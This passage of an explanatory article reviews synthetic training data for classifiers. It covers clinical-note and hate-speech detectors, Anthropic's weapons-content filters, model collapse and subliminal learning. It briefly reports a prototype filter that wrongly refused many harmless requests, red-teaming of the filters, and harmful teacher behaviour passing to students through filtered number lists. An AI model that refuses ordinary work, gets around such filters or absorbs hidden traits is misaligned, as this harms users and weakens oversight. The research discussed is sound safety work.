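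They also trained it on a few real notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and on both sets together. The three test sets were the remaining notes with inserted sentences, other notes from MIMIC-III, and notes from the researchers' own hospital in San Diego. These are the AUROC scores for domestic violence:

| Training data | Notes with inserted sentences | MIMIC-III | San Diego |
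|---|---|---|---|
| 592 synthetic notes | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 100 notes from MIMIC-III | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

RoBERTa could get the perfect score in the first column without learning how clinicians write. A classifier that flagged every generated sentence would find all the positives and wrongly flag only 40 of the 690 negatives, or 6%. To get a perfect score, RoBERTa must also have learned to tell the positive sentences from the denials. But the generated sentences don't always resemble clinical notes. One about homelessness refers to illnesses "commonly observed among individuals lacking stable housing", which sounds more like a textbook than a patient's record.

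The AUROC of 0.32 on MIMIC-III is worse than guessing, perhaps partly because of how the researchers chose candidate notes. They searched for "violence" or "abuse", and "abuse" also appears in phrases such as "alcohol abuse", so the negatives could have included many near-misses. They also cut notes to about 512 tokens, which could have removed the relevant sentence from a long record.

Adding the 100 real notes raised the score on MIMIC-III from 0.32 to 0.87. In San Diego, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.83, but that test set had only 50 positive patients. The margin of error for each score is about 0.06, so the difference may be due to chance. For the other two conditions, the mixed training set did best in San Diego. It scored 0.78 for homelessness, compared with 0.64 for synthetic notes alone and 0.69 for real notes alone. For food insecurity, the scores in the same order were 0.72, 0.57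 and 0.51.

Training on real notes from a different hospital sometimes worked less well than training on synthetic notes. The classifier trained on notes about domestic violence from MIMIC-III, a Boston collection, scored 0.95 on other notes from that collection but 0.25 on notes from San Diego. The Boston score suggests that 100 notes were enough for it to learn the task there, so a lack of training probably doesn't fully explain the low score in San Diego.

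The paper's F1 scores are less reliable than its AUROC scores. The figures for homelessness and domestic violence are almost identical, and the F1 of 0.96 reported for domestic violence on MIMIC-III is mathematically incompatible with an AUROC of 0.87.

### Surgical notes with few positives

A test with a more controlled shortage of positive examples gave smaller effects. In *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*, Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise three operations for cleft lip and palate from surgeons' notes. They used 630 real notes, including 86 for the first repair of a cleft lip, and had GPT-4o write an equal number of synthetic notes for each operation. The classifiers used logistic regression on ClinicalBERT embeddings. The researchers repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the patients, always testing on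 real notes.

Adding synthetic notes to the full set of real training notes changed AUROC by at most 0.004. The researchers then kept all of the real negatives but 5% of the real positives (two to four notes). Adding ten synthetic notes for each remaining positive raised AUROC from 0.915 to 0.929 for cleft lip and from 0.935 to 0.949 for cleft palate. When they kept 10% of the positives, the score for cleft palate rose slightly and the other two scores fell slightly.

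This fits the pattern in which synthetic data helps most when real positives are scarce, but the evidence is weak. The gains are smaller than the variation between splits, and each test set had only 13 to 20 positives on average. Cox and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC but not precision or recall, so the balance between false positives and false negatives is unknown. With 10% of the cleft-palate notes, adding the most synthetic notes raised AUROC from 0.945 to 0.956 but lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 94.7%. Accuracy probably fell because the extra positives led the classifier to flag more notes at the same threshold.

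The prompts also contained real notes. If these were not among the few left in the training set, the synthetic notes gave the classifier information that the baseline lacked. A surgeon who read 30 of the generated notes found that they copied the dictation style of the colleague whose notes were used as examples. A classifier trained on them might do worse on notes by surgeons who write more briefly.

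### IBM's hate-speech detector

IBM has used small classifiers, which it calls detectors, to check the output of language models for harmful text. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company deployed them in an experimental tool with more than 25,000 internal users. Users found that the detector for implicit hate (hateful text without open slurs) often flagged harmless text.

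The detector's training data was mainly short texts collected from people, but in the tool it had to classify answers from language models, which were often long and evasive. It also gave high scores to many of the texts it misclassified. The researchers let it abstain on texts that fitted both labels about equally well, which improved F1 on the rest by 3%. They also added harmless news-style texts to the training data and generated synthetic examples aimed at the false positives.

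Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) report the results of that last approach in *When in Doubt, Cascade*, although they call the classifier a social-bias detector. They first suspected that the length and evasiveness of the answers caused the detector's errors, but later found that many errors came from confusing the use of a hateful statement with a mention of one. For example, the detector flagged answers beginning "It is not accurate to say that", which may repeat a prejudice in order to reject it. The original training data apparently lacked such near-misses.

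To supply such examples, the researchers had Mixtral, an open model, list about 50 kinds of prejudice and then write pairs of biased and unbiased statements about each. It produced almost a million pairs in about a day, and removing duplicates left just over 300,000 texts. One pair contrasts "Pagans are superficial and materialistic" with a statement that pagans have different values and priorities. The second statement is unprejudiced but does not quote and reject the first, so the synthetic set may contain fewer true mentions than the researchers intended.

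The detectors were tested on 5,198 hateful texts and 5,198 replies arguing against them. In the cascade, the original detector classifies every text, and a second model, trained on synthetic data, rechecks the texts that the first one flags.

| Training data | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human datasets | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| Human datasets and about 1,000 synthetic texts | 70.6% | 4.0% |
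| About 1,000 synthetic texts | 43.3% | 9.4% |
| Full synthetic set | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| Cascade of two models | 32.7% | 8.3% |

Replacing the human datasets with the full synthetic set cut false alarms from about 4,280 to 1,900 and missed hateful texts from about 260 to 210. Because both kinds of error fell, the change did more than shift the decision threshold. The cascade offered little further benefit. It raised about 205 fewer false alarms than the model trained only on synthetic data, but missed about 220 more hateful texts.

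Mixing a few synthetic texts into the human datasets helped less than training on those few alone, probably because the human datasets outweighed them. This result goes against the usual advice to keep all the real data, but these human datasets came from other settings and did not train the detector to make the required distinction.

The results show that examples aimed at a known weakness can help, but people could also have written them, and the study did not compare synthetic examples with human-written ones. The full synthetic set was also very large. Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter language model built for content filtering, had a false positive rate of only 9.3% and missed 5.4% of the hateful texts. IBM's detectors had about 110 million parameters and could run without a graphics processor.

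This result still comes from a benchmark with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, unlike ordinary traffic. People wrote the replies to hateful texts, sometimes with help from a language model. Neither IBM paper reports how often the repaired detector raised false alarms in the internal tool, so the benefit to its users is unknown.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are designed to stop its Claude models from giving dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained these filters on synthetic data based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without the usual training to refuse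 harmful requests wrote questions and answers of both kinds, which other models then translated and reworded. The researchers also added harmless text, including questions written by contractors.

The prototype filter was a fine-tuned version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its design and thresholds were chosen to catch as much harmful text as possible. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical for normal use. An improved version covering the same dangers refused about 1.74%.

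Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content and, at the same time, added more kinds of rewording, recalibrated the thresholds and switched to a smaller base model to save money. The longer permitted list probably supplied more near-misses, and they write that such a list is essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests. But their experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from the longer list.

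The researchers then trained filters with a narrower constitution covering only chemical weapons. On 5,000 real conversations, these filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's web summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says this rise was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on people who ask them.

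These refusal rates are low partly because of how the researchers set the thresholds. They chose thresholds that caught as many harmful requests as possible while keeping refusals on public chat data below set limits, so better training data would mainly raise recall at those limits. In their most relevant experiment, they trained the smaller model on different amounts of data and measured recall at a fixed false positive rate. Recall rose substantially with more data and generally rose with more kinds of rewording. But the harmful test requests were constructed, so the experiment does not measure recall on live traffic.

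*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, two-stage system. A probe on Claude's internal activations screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate fine-tuned classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a shadow deployment from December 2025 to January 2026, the system scored real traffic without affecting the answers and flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

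This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.38, which was the increase in refusals in a small sample of conversations, with filters for chemical weapons only. The new figure is the share of all requests that the system flagged. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with a broader constitution, its refusal rate was 0.073%. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The new architecture therefore explains little of the apparent fall from 0.38. The architecture, base models, training methods and thresholds all changed between the published versions, so the lower rate cannot be attributed to the synthetic data alone.

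Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The figure does not measure how many harmful queries the system missed.

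### Why missed cases are hard to count

A deployed filter can have a known flag rate but unknown recall. Suppose it flags 500 of a million messages, and reviewers read all 500 and find 100 harmful ones. Precision is then 20%, and the false positive rate is about 0.04%. To calculate recall, the team must also know how many of the 999,500 unread messages are harmful.

Reading a random sample of unflagged messages gives only a rough estimate of recall unless the sample is very large. If reviewers check 3,000 unflagged messages and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 are harmful. But that allows for about 1,000 missed messages, so recall could be between 9% and 100%. To show that recall is at least 50%, they would have to read about 30,000 unflagged messages without finding a harmful one. Reviewers' mistakes add uncertainty, because a few wrong labels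 can outnumber the truly harmful messages.

Complaints are also one-sided, because they are more likely to reveal false positives than false negatives. Someone whose harmless message triggers a filter can see the mistake and report it, as IBM's users did, but a person who wanted harmful content has no reason to report that the filter let it through. A team that adjusts its filter mainly in response to complaints may therefore reduce false positives while false negatives increase unnoticed. Achintalwar and colleagues consider false negatives the worse error for users, because they expose people to harmful text.

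Teams can search for missed harmful messages more efficiently by reading extra messages that scored just below the threshold. To estimate how many the filter missed in total, they must weight each message they read by the inverse of its chance of selection. This method works poorly for harmful messages that score very low, as they are likely to do when the synthetic training data included no examples of their kind.

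Planted tests have a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues had testers make about 198,000 attempts to defeat their final system, which revealed one serious vulnerability. This is useful evidence about how well the system resists determined attackers. But the testers chose the attempts, so the result does not measure the filter's recall on harmful requests from ordinary users.

Researchers can estimate a filter's recall by using a second method to find harmful messages. If that method finds 200 and the filter caught 150 of them, the filter's recall is about 75%, provided that the two methods' misses are independent. Two classifiers trained on text from the same generator may miss the same messages, which would make this estimate too high. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier ranked attempted attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did,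 though all were trained on the same kind of data. Using a different type of model may therefore reduce the overlap, but it cannot guarantee independence.

Sources other than the text are better still. Gabriel and colleagues identified patients for their San Diego test set through interviews before surgery, then checked the notes. This could reveal cases in which a clinician described violence in unexpected words, which a search of MIMIC-III for "violence" or "abuse" would miss. A mail service can use customers' fraud reports in the same way, although these reports arrive late and many victims never make one.

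## Training on model output over successive generations

In most of the experiments so far, a classifier learned once from the output of a fixed generator. If each new model instead learns from the previous one's output and then supplies training data for the next, errors can build up from round to round. This can lead to model collapse, in which the models lose rare content and then quality. Most of the research concerns models that produce text or images, but a model with two parameters is enough to show the basic arithmetic.

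### What repeated refitting loses

Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and calculate their mean and variance. These two figures define a new normal distribution. Draw 100 numbers from the new distribution, refit, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. It comes out slightly too low on average, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n samples,

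expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round, so after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original. The mean also wanders, and by then its expected squared distance from the true mean equals the other 63% of the original variance. A typical run loses more variance than the expected value suggests, because a few runs keep a high variance and raise the average. In half of all runs, less than about 13% of the original variance remains.

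Dividing by 99 instead of 100 in the variance estimate removes the bias, so the expected variance no longer shrinks. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still falls to zero eventually, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The variance falls because chance losses and gains of the same percentage don't cancel out. A fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves 96% of the original variance.

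Rare items disappear in a similar way. Suppose fake job offers make up 1% of scams, and each generator reproduces exactly the mix in the 100 scams it learned from. The first sample contains no job offers with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, again 37%. If it contains none, neither the generator trained on it nor any later one will write them. The chance that job offers have disappeared is 53% by the second sample and about 84% by the tenth. Eventually only one type of scam remains, and the chance that it is job offers is 1%, their original share.

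Larger samples slow both processes. With 10,000 numbers a round, the expected variance would take 10,000 rounds to fall to 37% of its original value. Random sampling alone therefore does little damage to a large data set over a few rounds. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error, which more data does not remove. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

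The settings for generating text can also cause collapse, even without sampling error. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 changed word probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%. If a second model learned those probabilities perfectly and generated text at the same temperature, the probabilities would become 94%, 6% and 0.07%.

### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model continue each block for another 64. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a data set as large as the original. They repeated this process up to generation 9 and ran each experiment five times.

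They measured performance on real text by perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

In one condition, later generations trained only on generated text. Shumailov and colleagues describe the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. Either way, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. In the other condition, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole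 difference.

The samples deteriorated more visibly than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with church architecture, generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

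The researchers generated text with a beam search that followed the five most probable continuations. This favours typical wording and probably sped up the narrowing. The condition without real data also discarded everything from earlier rounds, although developers usually keep their old data.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared discarding old data with keeping it. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

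When each round's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the error on held-out original stories rose from round to round for every model. When the synthetic data was added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a control in which purely synthetic sets grew just as fast. Performance still declined, though more slowly than with replacement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment used no human text, but those stories still served as a fixed reference.

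Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed linear regression. In each round, the model labels the same T inputs with its own predictions plus random noise of variance σ², and the next model learns from those labels. If new labels replace old ones, the error after n rounds is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n,

where d is the number of features. Each round adds a fresh error of the same size to the errors it inherits. If the labels accumulate, the error is

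σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The labels from round i make up only 1/i of the training set when they arrive, so their noise moves the fit 1/i as far as it would alone. Squaring this gives 1/i². The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. In the control with growing synthetic sets, the terms are 1/i instead, and their sum grows slowly without limit. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error:

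| Rounds | Replace, same size | Replace, growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Accumulating batches limits the damage but adds no information about the real world. When nine of the ten batches are synthetic, the error is 1.55 times the first model's error, whereas it would be about a tenth of the first model's error if all ten had real labels.

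Models can avoid collapse even when old data is discarded, if the synthetic sets grow fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes simple estimation problems in which collapse does not occur when the sample grows faster than the round number, for example as t^1.1 in round t. In the linear case, that growth rate would cap the error at about 10.6 times its starting value.

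Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents it for maximum-likelihood models under standard assumptions, even as the real share of the data approaches zero. The paper also constructs models that learn correctly from enough real data but collapse arbitrarily quickly when synthetic data accumulates. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly despite accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

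### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. Three concern error on real data, which may rise slightly, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Four concern changes in the model's output: shrinking variance, the merging or loss of major categories, the loss of rare content, and the appearance of content that never occurs in reality. The last is a change in how quickly extra data improves a model.

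Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as avoiding collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise Shumailov and colleagues' paper for switching between definitions of collapse. In the paper's theorem about normal distributions, the distance from the truth grows without limit because the mean wanders, and the variance shrinks separately. They argue that the OPT-125m results show collapse in the sense that unreal content appeared, but not in the sense of endlessly growing error, merged categories or a loss of rare content. The error also settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which is collapse if any increase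 counts. Their reading seems too generous on rare content, because the growing share of highly probable text suggests that variety was declining, although the experiment did not directly measure whether rare Wikipedia content had disappeared.

Schaeffer was also an author of the accumulation study, so this review is not neutral. It still treats the loss of rare content as a serious concern, and this definition matters most for a spam filter because a generator could stop writing one type of scam and still keep a low average error.

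### How much real data a loop needs

A developer who collects text from the web each year gets a mixture of new human writing and model output, often without knowing which is which. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculated what happens in this case for a simple language model that estimates how often each possible next word occurs. In every round, a share α of the n training examples comes from the true distribution and the rest from the previous model. If n stays the same, the expected squared error Rₜ in round t is

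Rₜ = R₀ + (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)² Rₜ₋₁,

where R₀ is the error of the first model, trained only on real data. The R₀ term is the new sampling error in each round, and the rest is inherited. With 100 examples a round, the error settles at these levels:

| Fresh real data in each round | Final error, as a multiple of R₀ |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1% | 34 |
| 10% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 |

Including even a small share of real data in the training set greatly reduces the damage from training on model output over successive generations, but with a fixed sample size, no later model outperforms the first. If the sample size grows without limit and the share of real data stays above some minimum, the error falls to zero.

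This result is consistent with strong model collapse, where a fixed synthetic share leaves an error floor in a single round. Both results depend on the squared synthetic share times the generator's squared error. The generator's error is constant in strong model collapse, but here the generator is the previous model, whose error shrinks as its training set grows.

Improving on the first model can require a lot of data. If the first model had 100 real examples and only 10% of the next set is real, the second model needs about 520 examples, around 52 of them real, to do better than the first. Adding 52 real examples to the original 100 and generating nothing would cut the error by a third. Bakshi and Chakraborty's main calculation discards the original examples, but keeping them is better whenever they are still representative.

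Filtering the collected text with a detector of machine-written text can raise the share of real text in the training set. Suppose 10% of the collected text is real, and the detector keeps 90% of real texts and 20% of generated ones. Of every 1,000 texts, it keeps 90 real and 180 generated, so the real share rises to a third while the training set shrinks to 27% of its original size. As the generator improves, its text becomes harder to detect and the filter helps less, but the generated text also does less harm. A detector that mistakes unusual human writing for machine output could itself remove rare content.

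*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) studies how small an amount of real data can prevent collapse. The theory covers exponential families, a broad class of simple models that includes the normal distribution and the coin toss. When such a model trains only on its own output, the expected value of each average it tracks stays the same between rounds, but random fluctuations eventually push the model into a state with no variation. For example, a model of a coin toss ends up producing only heads or only tails.

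Adding one real observation to each round can prevent this, even if the model generates a huge number of synthetic ones. The synthetic observations only repeat the current estimate, and the more of them there are, the less the estimate drifts at random. The real observation always pulls the estimate towards the truth. A prior, which favours some parameter values over others, can sometimes help too, but not in every model tested.

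A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. If the real coin is fair and each round includes one real toss, their formula implies that in the long run the model's estimate of the probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. With ten real tosses a round, the estimate is typically within about 11 percentage points of the truth. If a type of scam makes up 5% of real messages and each round includes one real message, the model's estimate of that share would be below 1% about two thirds of the time. The type could return after disappearing, but in most rounds a classifier would be trained on few or no examples of it.

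### Models that learn from one another

Text on the web comes from many models, and each may learn from the others. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with arrows from each model to the models that train on its output. The network also includes real data sources, which have no arrows leading into them. Wu and colleagues define collapse as an error much larger than training on the same amount of real data would give.

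For linear regression and a wide class of other statistical models, collapse has been proved to depend on which models learn from which sources. A model is at risk if it learns, directly or through others, from any model that does not itself learn, directly or through others, from a stable source.

Suppose company A trains its scam-message generator only on the generator's own output, and company B trains its generator on real messages mixed with A's output. A's errors grow with each round and pass into B's generator, which collapses too, despite its real data. Company C uses no real messages, but its generator does not collapse because it learns only from the output of company D, which trains on real messages every round. B could also safely mix its real messages with its own output instead of A's, because that output would come from a generator trained on real messages.

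A model that nobody updates also counts as a stable source. Its errors stop growing, but other models can still learn them. The result therefore concerns only whether errors build up, and a stable network may still contain large errors.

### Checking generated data before training

In the work described so far, every synthetic example entered the next training set, good or bad. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied the effect of discarding the bad ones. Their starting point was that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one.

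In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space). Its most probable answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it listed 50 candidates, at least one was that close in 60.4% of cases, but the model often failed to identify a good one, since the candidate it rated most probable was that close in only 19.2% of cases.

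Their theory deals with a classifier, which makes it directly relevant to spam filters. A model labels real inputs in two equally common categories and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A verifier then keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the classifier trained on the surviving examples becomes perfect if p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

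and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it. The condition means that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. Without a verifier, φ and ψ are equal and the breakdown point is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%. If 60% of the original labels are wrong, 36 correct and 18 wrong labels survive from every 100, and the classifier can still learn the right rule.

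The verifier can therefore make many mistakes, as long as it removes enough wrong labels to leave the correct ones in the majority. But the formula uses only average rates. If the labelling model labels every fake delivery notice as harmless and the verifier accepts those labels, they will stay in the training data however good the averages are. Filtering also cannot add a type of scam that the generator never produced, and a verifier that rejects unusual messages would reduce the variety further.

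Feng and colleagues also tested selection on news summaries written by Llama 2. Models trained on unfiltered summaries did worse than the original generator, even with more data, while models trained on selected summaries could beat it. Llama 3, though newer, was worse at selecting Llama 2's summaries than Llama 2 was. A team should therefore use a sample that people have checked to measure how often a verifier keeps correct labels and how often it keeps wrong ones, rather than assume that a stronger model will be a better verifier.

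### Evidence from large-scale pre-training and the web

Most experiments on collapse use small models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of text. The training data were ordinary web pages, two kinds of synthetic text, and mixtures of these. Mistral 7B produced the synthetic text by either rephrasing web pages or writing new textbook chapters on topics suggested by keywords from the web. They then tested how well each model predicted human text from a range of sources.

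Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on the original web pages. But with large amounts of data, training on a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. A mixture with two thirds rephrased text did about equally well.

Textbook-style data carried more risk. Models trained on it alone made notably worse predictions than models trained on web text. Training on a mixture with one third textbook data gave better predictions than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds remained worse. Kang and colleagues consider these results consistent with theories of model collapse, and found no sign of deterioration with rephrased data at the scales they examined. Unlike a rephrased page, which retains the content of something a person wrote, a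 generated chapter contains only what the generator includes.

Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages for both the baseline and the rephrasing. Part of the gain may therefore come from cleaning up badly written text, and the gain would probably be smaller against a baseline of carefully selected pages. The study also covers only one round, so it does not show what would happen if one of these models rephrased the web to train the next model.

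The amount of machine-written text on the web affects how soon such loops could matter. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that a language model had written or edited them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. In samples from 2026, signs of AI writing appeared on about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

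These figures depend on an imperfect detector. Pew Research Center estimates the detector's false positive rate at about 1%, based on pages collected before ChatGPT existed. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random sample, so the 35% figure may not hold for recent pages in general. The estimates also count human text that a model has edited, which is closer to Kang and colleagues' rephrased pages than to text a model has written from scratch.

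On these numbers, the web's growth resembles accumulation much more than replacement. Most pages still show no sign of machine writing, and developers can keep archives from before 2022. But the proportion of human writing among new pages is falling, which matters most for topics that older pages don't cover, such as a new type of scam.

### Loops that involve classifiers

A classifier does not write text, so it cannot directly narrow the range of messages in a later training set. Its output can enter that set only as labels or as decisions about which messages to keep. Whether the results on collapse apply to a spam filter therefore depends on how the team produces its training data.

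In one-off training, a fixed generator writes or labels examples and the classifier learns from them once. Nothing is fed back to the generator, so errors cannot build up over rounds. If a team trains a new classifier from the same generator every year, each classifier receives similar errors from the generator but does not pass its own on to the next. All the experiments on mixing and replacement in the earlier sections used one-off training, so collapse over generations is not a reason to expect worse results from them.

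In a self-labelling loop, a classifier labels new real messages and the next classifier trains on those labels. Because the messages are real, rare scams stay in the collection, but their labels can be wrong. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' linear regression is a loop of this kind, because the inputs never change and only the labels come from earlier models. Its error grows because each round adds fresh noise to the labels. If each linear model trained on the exact predictions of the one before, the two models would be identical and the error would stay the same.

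A spam filter that copies its predecessor's labels keeps the same balance of missed scams and false alarms. Classifier A in the opening example found 300 of 500 scams among 10,000 messages and wrongly flagged 95 harmless ones. A successor that learns those labels perfectly will miss the same 200 scams and flag the same 95 harmless messages. Amin and colleagues proved that ordinary training can stall once most new labels come from earlier models.

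The balance can worsen if people check only the flagged messages. Reviewers would correct the 95 false alarms, but the 200 missed scams would enter the next training set labelled "harmless". The successor would learn to avoid A's false alarms but repeat its misses, and it might also miss similar scams that A had caught. Checking a random sample of unflagged messages would let reviewers find and correct some of the missed scams, although the sample must be large when scams are rare.

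Self-labelling can also improve a model. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) studied one round in which a student model learns from a teacher model's predictions on fresh unlabelled inputs. The two models are of the same type, and both use regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. If the teacher's penalty was too weak, the student's own penalty can remove some of the noise the teacher had fitted, but if the teacher's penalty was already too strong, the student may do much worse than the teacher.

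Dang and colleagues combine the two models' predictions:

final prediction = (1 − ξ) × teacher + ξ × student.

They proved that the best choice of ξ gives a lower error than the teacher in linear regression for almost every pair of penalties, and that such mixtures can also beat both models in logistic regression, a simple classifier. The best ξ is negative when the student amplifies the teacher's mistakes, because moving away from the student then corrects them.

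Unlabelled data alone can't be used to estimate the right ξ, because the teacher's predictions don't show where the teacher is wrong. A small set of real labels is enough. Adding more unlabelled data doesn't always help. The proofs cover only a single round, so repeating the process could have a different effect.

Repeated retraining of the generator is the case closest to model collapse. Suppose a team fine-tunes a generator on 1,000 scams, has it write 1,000 more, fine-tunes the next generator on those, and trains a new classifier in each round. If fake job offers make up 0.5% of scams, the first set contains about five. Even if each generator writes job offers at the same average rate as they occur in its training data, random sampling gives them about a 42% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Real generators would probably lose them sooner, because they tend to overproduce typical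 text. The classifier's false negative rate would then tend to rise first for fake job offers.

This would be hard to see in the overall figures. Losing every job-offer scam lowers total recall by at most half a percentage point, while a test set with 500 scams has a margin of error of about 4 points. False positives might fall if the remaining scams became more stereotyped and distinctive, or rise if the generated harmless messages no longer included near-misses, such as genuine bank alerts.

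None of these studies measures a text classifier's false positive and false negative rates over several rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) includes simulations with logistic regression but does not test a classifier on real messages. The predictions above are therefore based on theory and on experiments with generators.

A direct test would compare a generator retrained only on its latest output, one retrained on all accumulated data, and one given some new real scams each round. A fourth generator would not be retrained, to separate the effect of retraining from the effect of using generated text at all. After each round, researchers would train several classifiers on equal amounts of data and test them on the same real messages. They would need to report recall for each type of scam at a fixed false positive rate, and to include enough examples of rare types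 to detect a drop in recall on them.

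## Traits and errors passed on in a single round of training

A model can pick up a generator's faults in a single round of training. Wrong labels or unrepresentative texts are often the cause, and a careful reader could in principle find them in the training data. Since 2025, researchers have also studied traits that pass to a model through data with no visible sign of them.

### Subliminal learning

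In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. Their best-known experiment uses two copies of the same language model, a teacher and a student:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers.
3. They filter its answers to remove anything that refers to the trait.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
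5. They ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Preferences also passed through computer code and worked solutions to maths problems. When Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to behave harmfully, students picked up the behaviour from the teachers' number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

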